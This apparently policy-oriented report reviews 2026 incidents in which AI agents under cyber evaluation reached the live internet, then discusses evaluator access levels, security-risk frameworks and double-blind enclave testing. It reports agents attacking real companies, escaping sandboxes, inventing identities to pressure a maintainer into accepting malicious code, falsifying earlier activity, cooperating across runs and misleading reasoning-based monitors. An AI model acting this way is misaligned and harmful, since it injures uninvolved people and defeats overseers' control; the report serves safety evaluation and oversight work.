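| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

The two organisations Anthropic first managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions. This supports a warning from a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, quoted in Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), that there may be victims nobody knows about.

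Anthropic's first search was also incomplete. A later assessment by Anthropic describes a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target in Irregular's tests. Insurance Journal reported that a test environment had accidentally given Meta's models access to real systems.

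Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that staff normally check that an invented company name doesn't belong to a real company, but missed this match because the domain was little known. Irregular traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents. Irregular may have meant only the shared name, but a developer deciding whether to trust Irregular's other tests would need to know whether it did.

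Anthropic has also changed its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had reason to think their targets were simulated. Its later assessment found that the models had seen considerable evidence that the targets were real, and tended to interpret it in ways that justified continuing. When researchers edited Mythos 5's transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

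The research model that stopped the attack usually continued it when Anthropic reran the model from different points in the same transcript, so the original stop was less encouraging than it had seemed.

### AISI's 122 runs

At AISI, agents reached the internet through access the institute had given them so that they could download tools. AISI was testing seven models on two cyber ranges, and had also switched off the developers' cyber filters.

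Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI attributes 17 of these to Mythos 5 and two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

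According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

AISI's figures allow a rough comparison between models. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 accounts for the other nine of the ten runs. The last column gives the range of true rates reasonably consistent with each result (a 95% confidence interval), assuming the runs were independent.

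| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same underlying rate, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 50. That looks like fairly strong evidence that Mythos 5 is worse.

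But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and it shared accounts that later agents found and used. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that another developer's agent had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol might have done nothing wrong if AISI had tested it alone. Similarly, one Mythos 5 agent may have led several others to misbehave, so the nine runs could reflect far fewer than nine separate decisions.

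The sample shows that current models can do this, and that Mythos 5 did it several times under these conditions. It can't show how often either model would do it in ordinary use, where the filters are on and few people ask for a cyberattack. For a fairer comparison, AISI would have to stop agents from finding what other agents left behind and give every model the same correct instructions.

Other evaluators' rates look much lower than AISI's overall rate of one in 12. Anthropic reports six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, and Irregular reports incidents in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Much of the difference may come from what each organisation counted. Every agent in AISI's exercise had internet access, while Anthropic's total includes every run in which a model could have obtained it.

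Even if incidents are rare per run, a project with many runs can have a substantial chance of one. Irregular usually runs thousands of simulations or more before a model's release. If incidents occurred at a rate of one in 10,000 runs, 5,000 simulations would have a 39% chance of at least one incident.

### Two later incidents

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model got around the network limits of its training sandbox and reached a public chatbot. Its task was to find information, and it had already tried and failed to open a search engine directly. The Chinese newspaper report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) says OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

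The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept running for two and a half hours after the alarm, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI considered the incident less serious than the earlier ones, but it paused training, evaluation and tool use for its newest models.

On 9 October, Anthropic reported that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites, some of which belonged to the US government (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Unlike the summer's incidents, these happened during the company's internal use of Claude as well as in tests, so better cyber ranges alone would not prevent them.

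### Five causes

| Cause | Where it contributed |
|---|---|
| Evaluators granted internet access on purpose | AISI's runs, and Anthropic's internal evaluations |
| Someone misconfigured the isolation | Irregular's tests |
| Agents overcame the isolation | The Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI's September incident |
| Agents could not solve the task as set | The Hugging Face attack, and some runs at AISI and Irregular |
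| Staff looked for problems only afterwards | AISI's runs and Irregular's tests |

The remedy depends on whether the internet connection was accidental or deliberate. Irregular needed to check that its tests were really offline. AISI's sandbox worked as intended, and no agent tried to break out of it. AISI's mistake was to keep giving agents internet access after they had become capable of doing harm with it. AISI says it had considered the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

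Neither of these remedies would have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because those agents found a previously unknown flaw in the controls around them, which no checklist could have included. The overlapping layers that ASD recommends matter most against flaws of this kind.

Impossible tasks deserve more attention than they usually get. An honest agent will fail at a broken task, but one that persists after trying every permitted route has only forbidden routes left. Tests at three organisations created this situation by accident. In OpenAI's tests, some flaws couldn't be exploited. At AISI, a faulty prompt led some agents to think there was no solution within the rules. In Irregular's tests, some agents turned to real companies after they failed to reach the simulated target.

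Some of AISI's agents went outside the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly, so broken tasks don't fully explain the behaviour.

Instructions could have helped too. AISI's prompt listed the networks agents were allowed to attack and several they weren't, but didn't cover what agents were allowed to do on the internet. Anthropic gave its models no limits on where to look and wrongly told them they were offline. The early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. Evaluators could give every agent a way to report a broken task and stop, which would take very little effort and would also reveal faults in the test.

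Cyber tests are hard to monitor because the agent is supposed to be attacking something. Irregular explains that ordinary security software flags most of the legitimate activity, and that the real incidents usually came hundreds of steps into a run. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of incidents and wrongly flags 1% of normal runs. In 10,000 runs with one real incident, staff would get about 100 false alarms and probably one real one.

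A monitor that reads the model's reasoning can also be misled by it. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old transcripts, the ones that reviewed reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that its targets were simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the incidents reliably. AISI's alarm came from unusual data transfers, which can be detected however a model describes its actions. In a test meant to be offline, any contact with an outside address should be enough to stop the run.

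Some incidents were discovered much faster than others. Discovery took minutes with OpenAI's September monitoring and up to three days at AISI. Anthropic took about three months to find its April incident and about seven months to find its January incident.

### What the operators changed

AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alarm on 28 July, stopped the related evaluations and cut off internal access to its most capable models. In August it promised several changes:

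- tighter network controls in its cyber ranges, of the kind it already used in all its other evaluations
- internet access only when someone has actively justified it
- monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run
- checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route
- an audit of past evaluations for similar behaviour.

On 1 October AISI published an update on the security changes it had made to its evaluations of the most advanced models, and on the work that remained.

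Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its search first found suspicious transcripts. By early September it had a system that blocks apparent escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person, and had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, according to Fortune (2026). It also set requirements that outside partners must meet before testing unreleased models without cyber safeguards. In October it ended live internet access in its internal evaluations. Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) adds that the company plans to report on its models' behaviour more often.

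Irregular disabled the evaluation with the shared name and increased its manual review of what models do. It also plans to check its tests for new overlaps with real domains before each run, since someone could register a fictional company's name at any time.

OpenAI made the largest changes, in several stages. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped using its most advanced models for research in which they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI rearranged its networks so that one compromised job could not open a path to the internet by itself.

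The September incident showed that these changes were not enough. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described new offline environments for training and evaluation. The company had its strongest models attack them. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. This is a warning to other evaluators, who often treat a virtual machine as their safest option.

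OpenAI published its current safety measures in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), training now takes place offline, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Operators can also halt a research job, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds.

An agent issuing one command every 30 seconds could issue one or two more during the 35 seconds it takes to halt it, compared with 300 in September. But those 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order to halt. If monitoring again took 15 minutes to detect a problem, the agent could issue about 30 commands in that time, so faster detection would now help more than a faster halt.

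### Full isolation or controlled access

Software companies have isolated their sandboxes from the internet for a generation. Some security experts now want evaluators of the most capable models to go further and use an air gap, running the model on equipment with no physical connection to the internet or other systems. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting company Accenture, told Alspach that air-gapping "kind of isn't optional anymore". He argues that evaluators should leave agents no way out because the agents will look for weaknesses in each layer of containment.

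Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, and others argue that some models need controlled access to realistic online environments, which may include the internet. Lahav told Insurance Journal that testers have to get "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario" to measure what a model can do. Real attackers use the internet, so a model might do badly in an offline test but still be dangerous after release. Lahav's company has an interest in how people see the problem, because it sells such tests and made the mistake that exposed real companies, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

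An air gap would have prevented agents from reaching outside victims in all of these incidents, but it would not necessarily have stopped OpenAI's agents from cooperating, falsifying transcripts or attacking other machines on the same side of the gap. Air gaps are also impractical for many outside evaluators, who send requests to a model on its developer's servers. To use one, they would need a copy of the model or a place to work at the developer's site.

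Alternatives to live internet access also weaken the case for it. AISI opened the internet so that agents could download tools, but an evaluator could put copies of those tools on a local server. Live access is harder to replace when a test depends on current websites or people's reactions, though evaluators can still build imitation websites and hire consenting participants. It is hard to see what test would justify letting an agent deceive someone who has not consented.

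More convincing test environments also make it easier for a model to mistake a real company for another imitation. In Anthropic's third incident, the internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real, and concluded that it was a complete replica. Evaluators who use realistic simulations therefore need strong isolation as well.

Simulations can still reproduce some of the bad behaviour without putting anyone at risk. When Anthropic recreated an exercise that could not be solved within the rules, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing to do so about 30% of the time. But AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

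These results don't settle how the models would act on the real internet. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

### What evidence would decide it

Irregular and Lahav base their argument on what attackers do, and don't report how much a model's score changes when it is tested offline. Evaluators could measure this by giving the same models the same tasks under three conditions: fully offline, offline with local copies of tools and documentation, and online with access only to approved sites.

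If the second and third conditions gave similar scores, there would be little reason to risk live access for that kind of task. If the online scores were clearly higher, evaluators could read the logs to see what the agents had used. If the advantage came from a manual missing from the local server, evaluators could copy it there, but an advantage from constantly changing websites would support Lahav's position.

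The experiment would need more runs than AISI's. An evaluator would need about 360 independent runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 60% to 70% at the usual 5% significance threshold. The evaluator would also have to make sure every task had a solution and prevent agents from leaving anything for one another.

Higher scores alone would not justify live access, because the controls also have to work, and a record without escapes is weak evidence that they do. After 1,000 runs without an escape, the true escape rate could still be as high as one in 330. It would take about 30,000 such runs to be reasonably sure that the rate is below one in 10,000. An evaluator can learn more from each run by telling strong agents to try to escape, as OpenAI did, with an offline copy of the approved sites so that a successful escape harms nobody.

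## How can outsiders test a model without exposing its secrets?

Developers rarely give outside evaluators a copy of a model, because the weights are most of what a competitor or a spy would want to steal. But if evaluators test the model on the developer's servers, the developer could see their questions. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue that outside testing has to protect both sides' secrets, and that existing methods are particularly weak at protecting the evaluator's.

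### Three levels of access

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to test it. Higher levels include everything in the levels below.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
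| AL1 (black-box) | Its answers and written reasoning, versions from different points in training, a version without training to refuse, and the option to turn off safety filters | The standing instructions it receives, the sensitive topics in its training data, its safeguards, and brief statements about the developer's own tests | At least 20 |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Further training on the evaluator's examples, the probabilities of possible outputs, and the safety filters' responses | Tool settings and detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods | At least 20 |
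| AL3 (white-box) | The model's internal calculations, further training towards any goal the evaluator chooses, and direct access to the filters | A breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, and the thresholds at which filters act | More than 20 |

Even AL1 gives an evaluator much more than a paying customer gets, and more than some evaluators have had in practice. Apollo Research and AISI, for example, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

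### One cyber test at each level

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help someone break into a hospital's computers. It writes 100 small programs, each with one security flaw, and asks the model to exploit them. (The scores below are invented.)

At AL1, the released version of the model succeeds on four programs. Its written reasoning shows that it refused many of the tasks, so the evaluator switches to the version without refusal training and turns off the filters. This version succeeds on 22. The developer confirms, as OpenAI once did for METR, that its own results don't contradict this, but the evaluator can't check that claim. The evaluator also can't be sure why the model failed on the other 78 programs. The model may lack the ability, need a better prompt or be doing badly on purpose.

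At AL2, the evaluator can look for abilities that rarely show up in the model's answers. Suppose a program has a flaw that a single short command can exploit, and the model produces that command once in 1,000 attempts. If the evaluator samples 100 answers, it has about a 10% chance of seeing the command. With access to the model's probabilities, it can calculate the 0.1% figure directly. This matters because an attacker who tried 5,000 times would almost certainly get the command. The model's chance of producing a working exploit is at least 0.1%, since it might also produce other commands that work.

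The evaluator then trains the model further on a few hundred solved examples, and the score rises to 45. Some of the increase may come from a new skill that the training taught rather than a hidden one that it revealed. This difference matters less if customers can also train the model, because an attacker could do the same.

At AL3, the evaluator can investigate whether the model is holding back on the remaining 55 programs. The evaluator could record the model's internal activity when it is trying and when it has been told to fail, then train a simple classifier to tell the two apart. If the classifier flags ten of the 55 failures as deliberate, the evaluator has a reason to examine those ten more closely, but not proof that the model held back. The developer's full test reports might also show that its own staff reached a score of 60 with better tools.

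The case for AL3 comes mostly from research on open models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They thought AL2 was "clearly within reach" for the leading companies, because developers can provide most of it through a controlled interface without releasing the weights. AL2 still carries some risk, since researchers have used output probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design.

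The three kinds of access also depend on one another. An evaluator with five days can't read hundreds of pages of internal reports, so more information would help little. Access to probabilities can partly make up for a short test because the evaluator needs fewer samples.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for the largest jumps or when a release decision depends on the result. But a developer may not know how large the jump is until someone has tested the model thoroughly. The developer could start at AL1 and agree beforehand on a score, such as 20 of the 100 programs, that would trigger deeper access.

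### What the EU's Code leaves open

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's requirements for the most capable models. Companies that sign it commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". That access includes, "where appropriate", a model's internal components and versions without safeguards.

The Code doesn't specify which kind of access is sufficient for which test. According to Charnock and colleagues, "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. They match these to access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3, an interpretation they acknowledge others may dispute. The Code is clearest about time, treating at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations.

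In the hospital example, the developer might offer the version without refusal training but not allow further training. It could argue that other companies do the same. The evaluator could reply that this isn't sufficient, because the score doubled when it trained the model. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, the Code's wording doesn't clearly settle the argument.

Best practice is also an awkward standard here, because the Code defines it as what model providers accept. If every developer gave evaluators little access, limited access could become best practice. Charnock and colleagues relied on public information about what companies already do, so their levels partly share this problem.

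### RUSI's seven risks

Developers' usual reason for limiting access is security. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, try to make that concern more specific. They work with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They consulted 39 people through three online workshops, held between October and December 2025, and individual consultations with experts. Participants included evaluators, security specialists and staff from AI companies. Google supported the project, and at least one of its employees took part.

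They identify seven risks of giving outsiders access to a closed model. The examples are real incidents or allegations that they cite.

| Risk | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers | OpenAI said DeepSeek may have imitated its models this way |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model | US prosecutors accused a former Google employee of stealing AI trade secrets |
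| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for example by adding a hidden trigger | The maker of WormGPT, a tool for criminals, claimed to have trained an open model on data about malicious software |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets around the safeguards without changing the model | Researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak private data |
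| Accidental exposure | Someone reveals sensitive material by mistake | Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the weights ended up on a file-sharing network |
| Credential compromise | Someone steals a password or access token | Thieves used a chatbot company's tokens to get into its customers' data |
| Access persistence | Access stays open after the work has finished | A contractor left a folder about training Anthropic's models open to anyone |

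They treat an eighth item, weaponisation, as a possible outcome of the others. For example, an attacker might use a stolen model to carry out cyberattacks.

Only the LLaMA leak involved a developer sharing a model with outside researchers. Hurel and colleagues say that their examples are not necessarily about evaluation and that some of the threats are hypothetical. Companies disclose few incidents, so the short public record doesn't prove that evaluators are safe. But it gives developers little reason to refuse all deeper access because of leaks.

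### The access–risk matrix

The matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each risk. Hurel and colleagues refer to six types of access in their summary but list seven in their first table. The matrix has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation results. The table below shows six of the rows and five of the risks. A dash means Hurel and colleagues considered the risk not applicable.

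| Type of access | Theft | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure | Access persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Tools and outside connections | – | – | Medium | – | High |
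| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

"High" means that an attack would be much harder without that type of access, "Medium" that the access makes the attack meaningfully easier, and "Low" that it helps only indirectly. The ratings don't measure how likely an attack is or how much harm it would do. For example, asking the model questions is rated High for safety bypass and reading its internals is rated High for theft, but a stolen model would usually be far more serious than one successful jailbreak. Finding jailbreaks is also part of an evaluator's job, and any customer can try once the company releases the model.

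In the hospital example, the evaluator only asks the model questions at AL1. Training the model at AL2 changes its internals, which raises the risk of manipulation to High. The evaluator would be training a separate copy, though, so its changes never reach customers if the developer deletes that copy afterwards. The matrix gives the same rating whether or not the developer takes this precaution.

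The ratings are expert judgements, informed by research and reported incidents. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and expect others to revise them. They don't report how much the experts disagreed, so readers can't tell a unanimous High from a narrow one. Some entries also look doubtful. The category "Tools and outside connections", for example, includes access tokens, and an earlier table in the paper links it to stolen credentials, but the matrix marks that risk as not applicable.

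The framework also deals mostly with people who misuse access and leaves out harm that a model causes without being directed to. This omission was easier to justify in May 2026 than after agents under test attacked real companies that July.

RUSI borrows its three access levels from Charnock and colleagues but assigns some items differently. Charnock and colleagues put the model's written reasoning and standing instructions in AL1, while RUSI puts the raw reasoning and the instructions in AL2. An evaluator who asked for "AL1" could therefore get less than it expected, so a contract should list each item instead of naming only a level.

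### Controls and who is responsible

Hurel and colleagues propose technical, procedural and contractual controls for each risk. These are some of them:

| Risk | Technical | Procedural | Contractual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Encrypted computing, no exports | Log and review sessions | Destroy data afterwards |
| Reconstruction | Limit the interface to the agreed test | Review patterns of questions | No training of imitations |
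| Jailbreak | Isolate any further training | Limit the time for attacks | Disclose flaws responsibly |
| Weaponisation | Match access to clearance or the scope of the test | Vet evaluators | Report dangerous abilities within a set number of hours |
| Accidental exposure | Tools that detect leaks | Security training | Report incidents |
| Stolen credentials | Hardware security keys | Watch for unusual activity | Assess the evaluator's security first |
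| Access persistence | Credentials that expire automatically | A checklist for ending access | A fixed end date |

The developer is responsible for every technical control and for the procedural controls against reconstruction. The developer and the evaluator share responsibility for all the other procedural controls and for every contractual one.

The evaluator is not solely responsible for any of the controls, although the summary suggests that it would be for some. Joint responsibility makes sense for agreeing on rules, but it can leave each side assuming the other will carry them out. If the evaluator saves 22 working attacks on a laptop, only the evaluator can make sure they are deleted, so the contract should name the person who will delete them.

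The list also has no row for model manipulation, even though Hurel and colleagues consider changing a model's internals the riskiest type of access. The most obvious control, isolating any further training, appears under jailbreaks. A developer using the list as a checklist could find this control there, but might not realise that it also protects the released model from tampering.

Many of these controls are cheap. For the hospital test, the developer could issue credentials that expire after the 20th working day, require a hardware key for each login and keep the evaluator's trained copy on a separate server, all without preventing the evaluator from doing the test.

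Hurel and colleagues also propose that developers, evaluators and policymakers agree on common terms and access levels, set shared standards for secure access, and revise both as threats, laws and test methods change. The terms are a good place to start because there are two versions of AL1.

### Testing with both sides' secrets hidden

RUSI's controls mainly protect the developer. On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a method that is also meant to protect the evaluator. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests in which the evaluator could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the evaluator's questions. Google DeepMind ran the pilot with AVERI, OpenMined, MLCommons (an industry consortium that builds benchmarks) and Singapore's AI safety institute. A joint technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing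 and colleagues, 2026), gives the details, and four of its authors are from AVERI.

The method uses an enclave, a protected part of a computer where the chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the company that owns the computer should be unable to read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a fingerprint of the software in the enclave. Both sides can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the one they expect. If someone has changed the software, the fingerprints won't match.

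A fingerprint isn't much use unless the user knows what the software does. Ideally the code is public and anyone can rebuild it and get the same fingerprint. Trask and colleagues describe the whole procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the model and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares its questions and any code for scoring the answers.
2. One of them starts an enclave and pays for it. This gives that side the power to switch the enclave off, but no other special power.
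3. Each side asks the enclave for its signed fingerprint and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or the questions to practise on.
5. Each side uploads its code and secret material to the enclave.
6. Each side reviews and approves the other's code, in which the secret parts may be blacked out.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side they agreed should have them.

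The sixth step is risky because blacked-out code could secretly copy the questions and send them to the developer. Trask and colleagues solve this with an approved list of simple operations, such as adding two sets of numbers, none of which can send data anywhere. Software checks that the blacked-out code uses only these operations. The evaluator doesn't learn how the developer has combined them, but knows that no combination can leak the questions.

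### What the pilot tested

Google ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on its own cloud service, using an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 chip. AVERI tested the model with questions from AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The questions came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. AVERI staff decrypted and evaluated the answers. Singapore's institute ran a separate test with its own private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

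Trask and colleagues report that the evaluations worked but don't give any scores. Their result is therefore about the method, and a buyer can't use it to judge how safe Gemini is. This focus on method fits AVERI's wider aims. Its founder, Brundage, wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that the organisation was not trying to be "the auditors exactly" but planned pilots to get auditing started.

Scores would still have been useful, because comparing Gemini's results on AILuminate's public and reserve questions could have shown how much difference the extra secrecy makes. They would have needed cautious interpretation, though, because MLCommons warns that AILuminate results can vary considerably from a model's actual behaviour.

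The pilot also provides little evidence about how much extra computing is needed. The report gives a figure of less than 5%, but the source is a 2023 article by Nvidia, not a measurement of Gemini.

### Who AVERI had to trust

In theory, an evaluator using an enclave has to trust the chip manufacturers and rely on them not to conspire with the cloud provider. In the pilot, AVERI also had to trust Google in several ways.

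Google couldn't rewrite Gemini's software to use only open-source operations without a major engineering effort, so AVERI couldn't inspect all the code, and the approved list didn't cover everything. Nobody outside Google could build a fully identical copy of the enclave's operating system, because the process uses private keys. Google's own service also signed and verified the report on what was running. Trask and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement.

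Google therefore owned the model, provided the cloud and took part in the checking process. The pilot protects fairly well against accidents, because the questions never pass through the ordinary systems where someone might save them and later use them for training. It protects less well against a developer determined to cheat. An evaluator could depend less on the developer by using another company's cloud and an independent service to verify the fingerprint, but the developer would then have to trust that cloud with its weights.

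Enclaves can also have ordinary security flaws. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits reports finding 28 issues in a different enclave system. Eight were serious enough that attackers might have got around the system's privacy protections. Google's enclave doesn't necessarily have similar flaws, but an evaluator with very sensitive questions should ask for an independent review first.

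### What double-blind tests can't do yet

The pilot's evaluators saw only the model's answers, so they could not have done most of the AL2 and AL3 work in the hospital example. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an enclave that would let evaluators analyse a model's internal calculations without seeing the weights, and would limit how much information could leave the enclave. If the enclave worked, developers would have less reason to refuse white-box access.

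Larger models are another difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fitted on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, but a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips for its weights alone. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to groups of connected machines.

The seven steps also don't include a check that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. A developer could in principle upload a more cautious version for the test. To rule this out, the developer could publish a fingerprint of the tested weights and let an independent party confirm that its public service runs the same weights.

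Secrecy makes some of RUSI's controls harder to apply. Hurel and colleagues want developers to review patterns of questions for signs that someone is training an imitation of their model, but in a double-blind test the developer can't read the questions. It could limit the number and length of the answers instead. This would hardly affect a test with a few thousand short questions, but it could hinder an agent that needs hours to complete a task.

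An enclave stops people from reading the data inside it but won't necessarily stop an agent from attacking something outside, so it doesn't replace a sandbox. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could shut down automatically if a model tampered with the software used to test it, but they haven't tested this.

### How PySyft fits in

PySyft, the software that coordinated the pilot, also works without an enclave. OpenMined, a non-profit, has been developing it since 2017 so that one organisation can learn something from another's data without receiving a copy.

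Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a hospital's discharge letters contain the wrong dose. The hospital gives the researcher fake letters with the same layout. The researcher writes a program that counts errors, tries it on the fake letters and sends it to the hospital. The hospital reads and approves the program, then runs it on the real letters. It returns only the count, so the researcher never sees a patient's record.

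This protects the hospital's data but not the researcher's question, because the hospital can read the program. That is usually acceptable in medical research. In a safety test, the evaluator most wants to hide the questions, so the double-blind method moves the work into an enclave that neither side can read.

| Method | What the owner of the model or data sees | What the outsider sees | What has to be trustworthy |
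|---|---|---|---|
| Questions sent to the developer's servers | Questions and answers | Answers | The developer's promise not to keep the questions |
| A copy of the weights | Nothing, unless the evaluator shares it | The whole model | The evaluator's security |
| PySyft on the owner's computers | The outsider's program and the result | The result | The owner, to run the approved program honestly |
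| PySyft in an enclave (double-blind) | The evaluator's code, with any secret parts hidden | Answers | The chips, the cloud provider and any code that nobody outside could inspect |

With any of these methods, the results can reveal more than the owner intended. A program that counts wrong doses among patients over 100 years old might identify one person. A model's answers can help someone imitate it even if the weights stay encrypted. Whoever approves the test still has to consider first what the results could reveal.

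Anthropic and Britain's AISI had already tried PySyft with enclaves in 2024. That trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side risked exposing a secret. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the trial as useful for finding missing security features. The 2026 pilot was an advance because both the model and the questions were confidential.

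Both projects found that human work was a bigger bottleneck than computing. Trask and colleagues say most of the difficulty now lies in legal agreements and code review. They hope checking an enclave will eventually be as simple as looking for the padlock in a web browser. Until then, an evaluator with only 20 working days should settle the contract and review the code before those days begin.

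## Who should run and pay for the facilities?

Outside testing needs lawyers, code reviewers and engineers. Their employer could be a central government institute, a network of specialised labs, a market of private assurance firms or the developers themselves. All four arrangements exist in some form, and they differ most in who chooses the tester and who can stop paying.

| Arrangement | Independence from developers | Access to models | Expertise | Who pays for the work | Who probably pays for harm |
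|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | High, though ministers set its priorities | Good where developers agree | Strong on national security | Taxpayers | Taxpayers, or nobody |
| Network of labs | Depends on each lab's host | Better for products than for closed models | Strong in each lab's own field | Grants, public bodies and clients | The lab or its host |
| Commercial market | Weak if the developer chooses the firm | Whatever the contract allows | Uneven | The client | The firm, its insurer or the client |
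| Inside the developer | Weak for staff, better for outsiders who can publish | The deepest | Strong on the developer's own systems | The developer, or taxpayers if the testers are officials | The developer |

The last column is the least certain because a victim might have to sue several organisations to find out which one owes the money.

### A government institute

In 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became AISI. CEPA, a think tank, reports that the institute hired people from Google DeepMind and other leading companies, which helped it win developers' trust. AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to test their models before release, and has evaluated more than 30 models.

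The agreements have had some effect. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons. According to CEPA, all of them were gone by the release. Government testers can also draw on secret intelligence about real threats, which developers don't have.

But AISI can't force a developer to take part or to delay a release, and the least careful companies may be the least willing to cooperate. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, none of which is among the four companies CEPA names. AISI can test models that anyone can download, as it has with DeepSeek's, but nobody can recall such a model after its release.

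*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes the American government's more secretive process. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, directed national security agencies to build classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks its developer for up to 30 days' access before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. That maximum is about 21 working days, which is close to the minimum that the EU's Code describes as appropriate for most evaluations.

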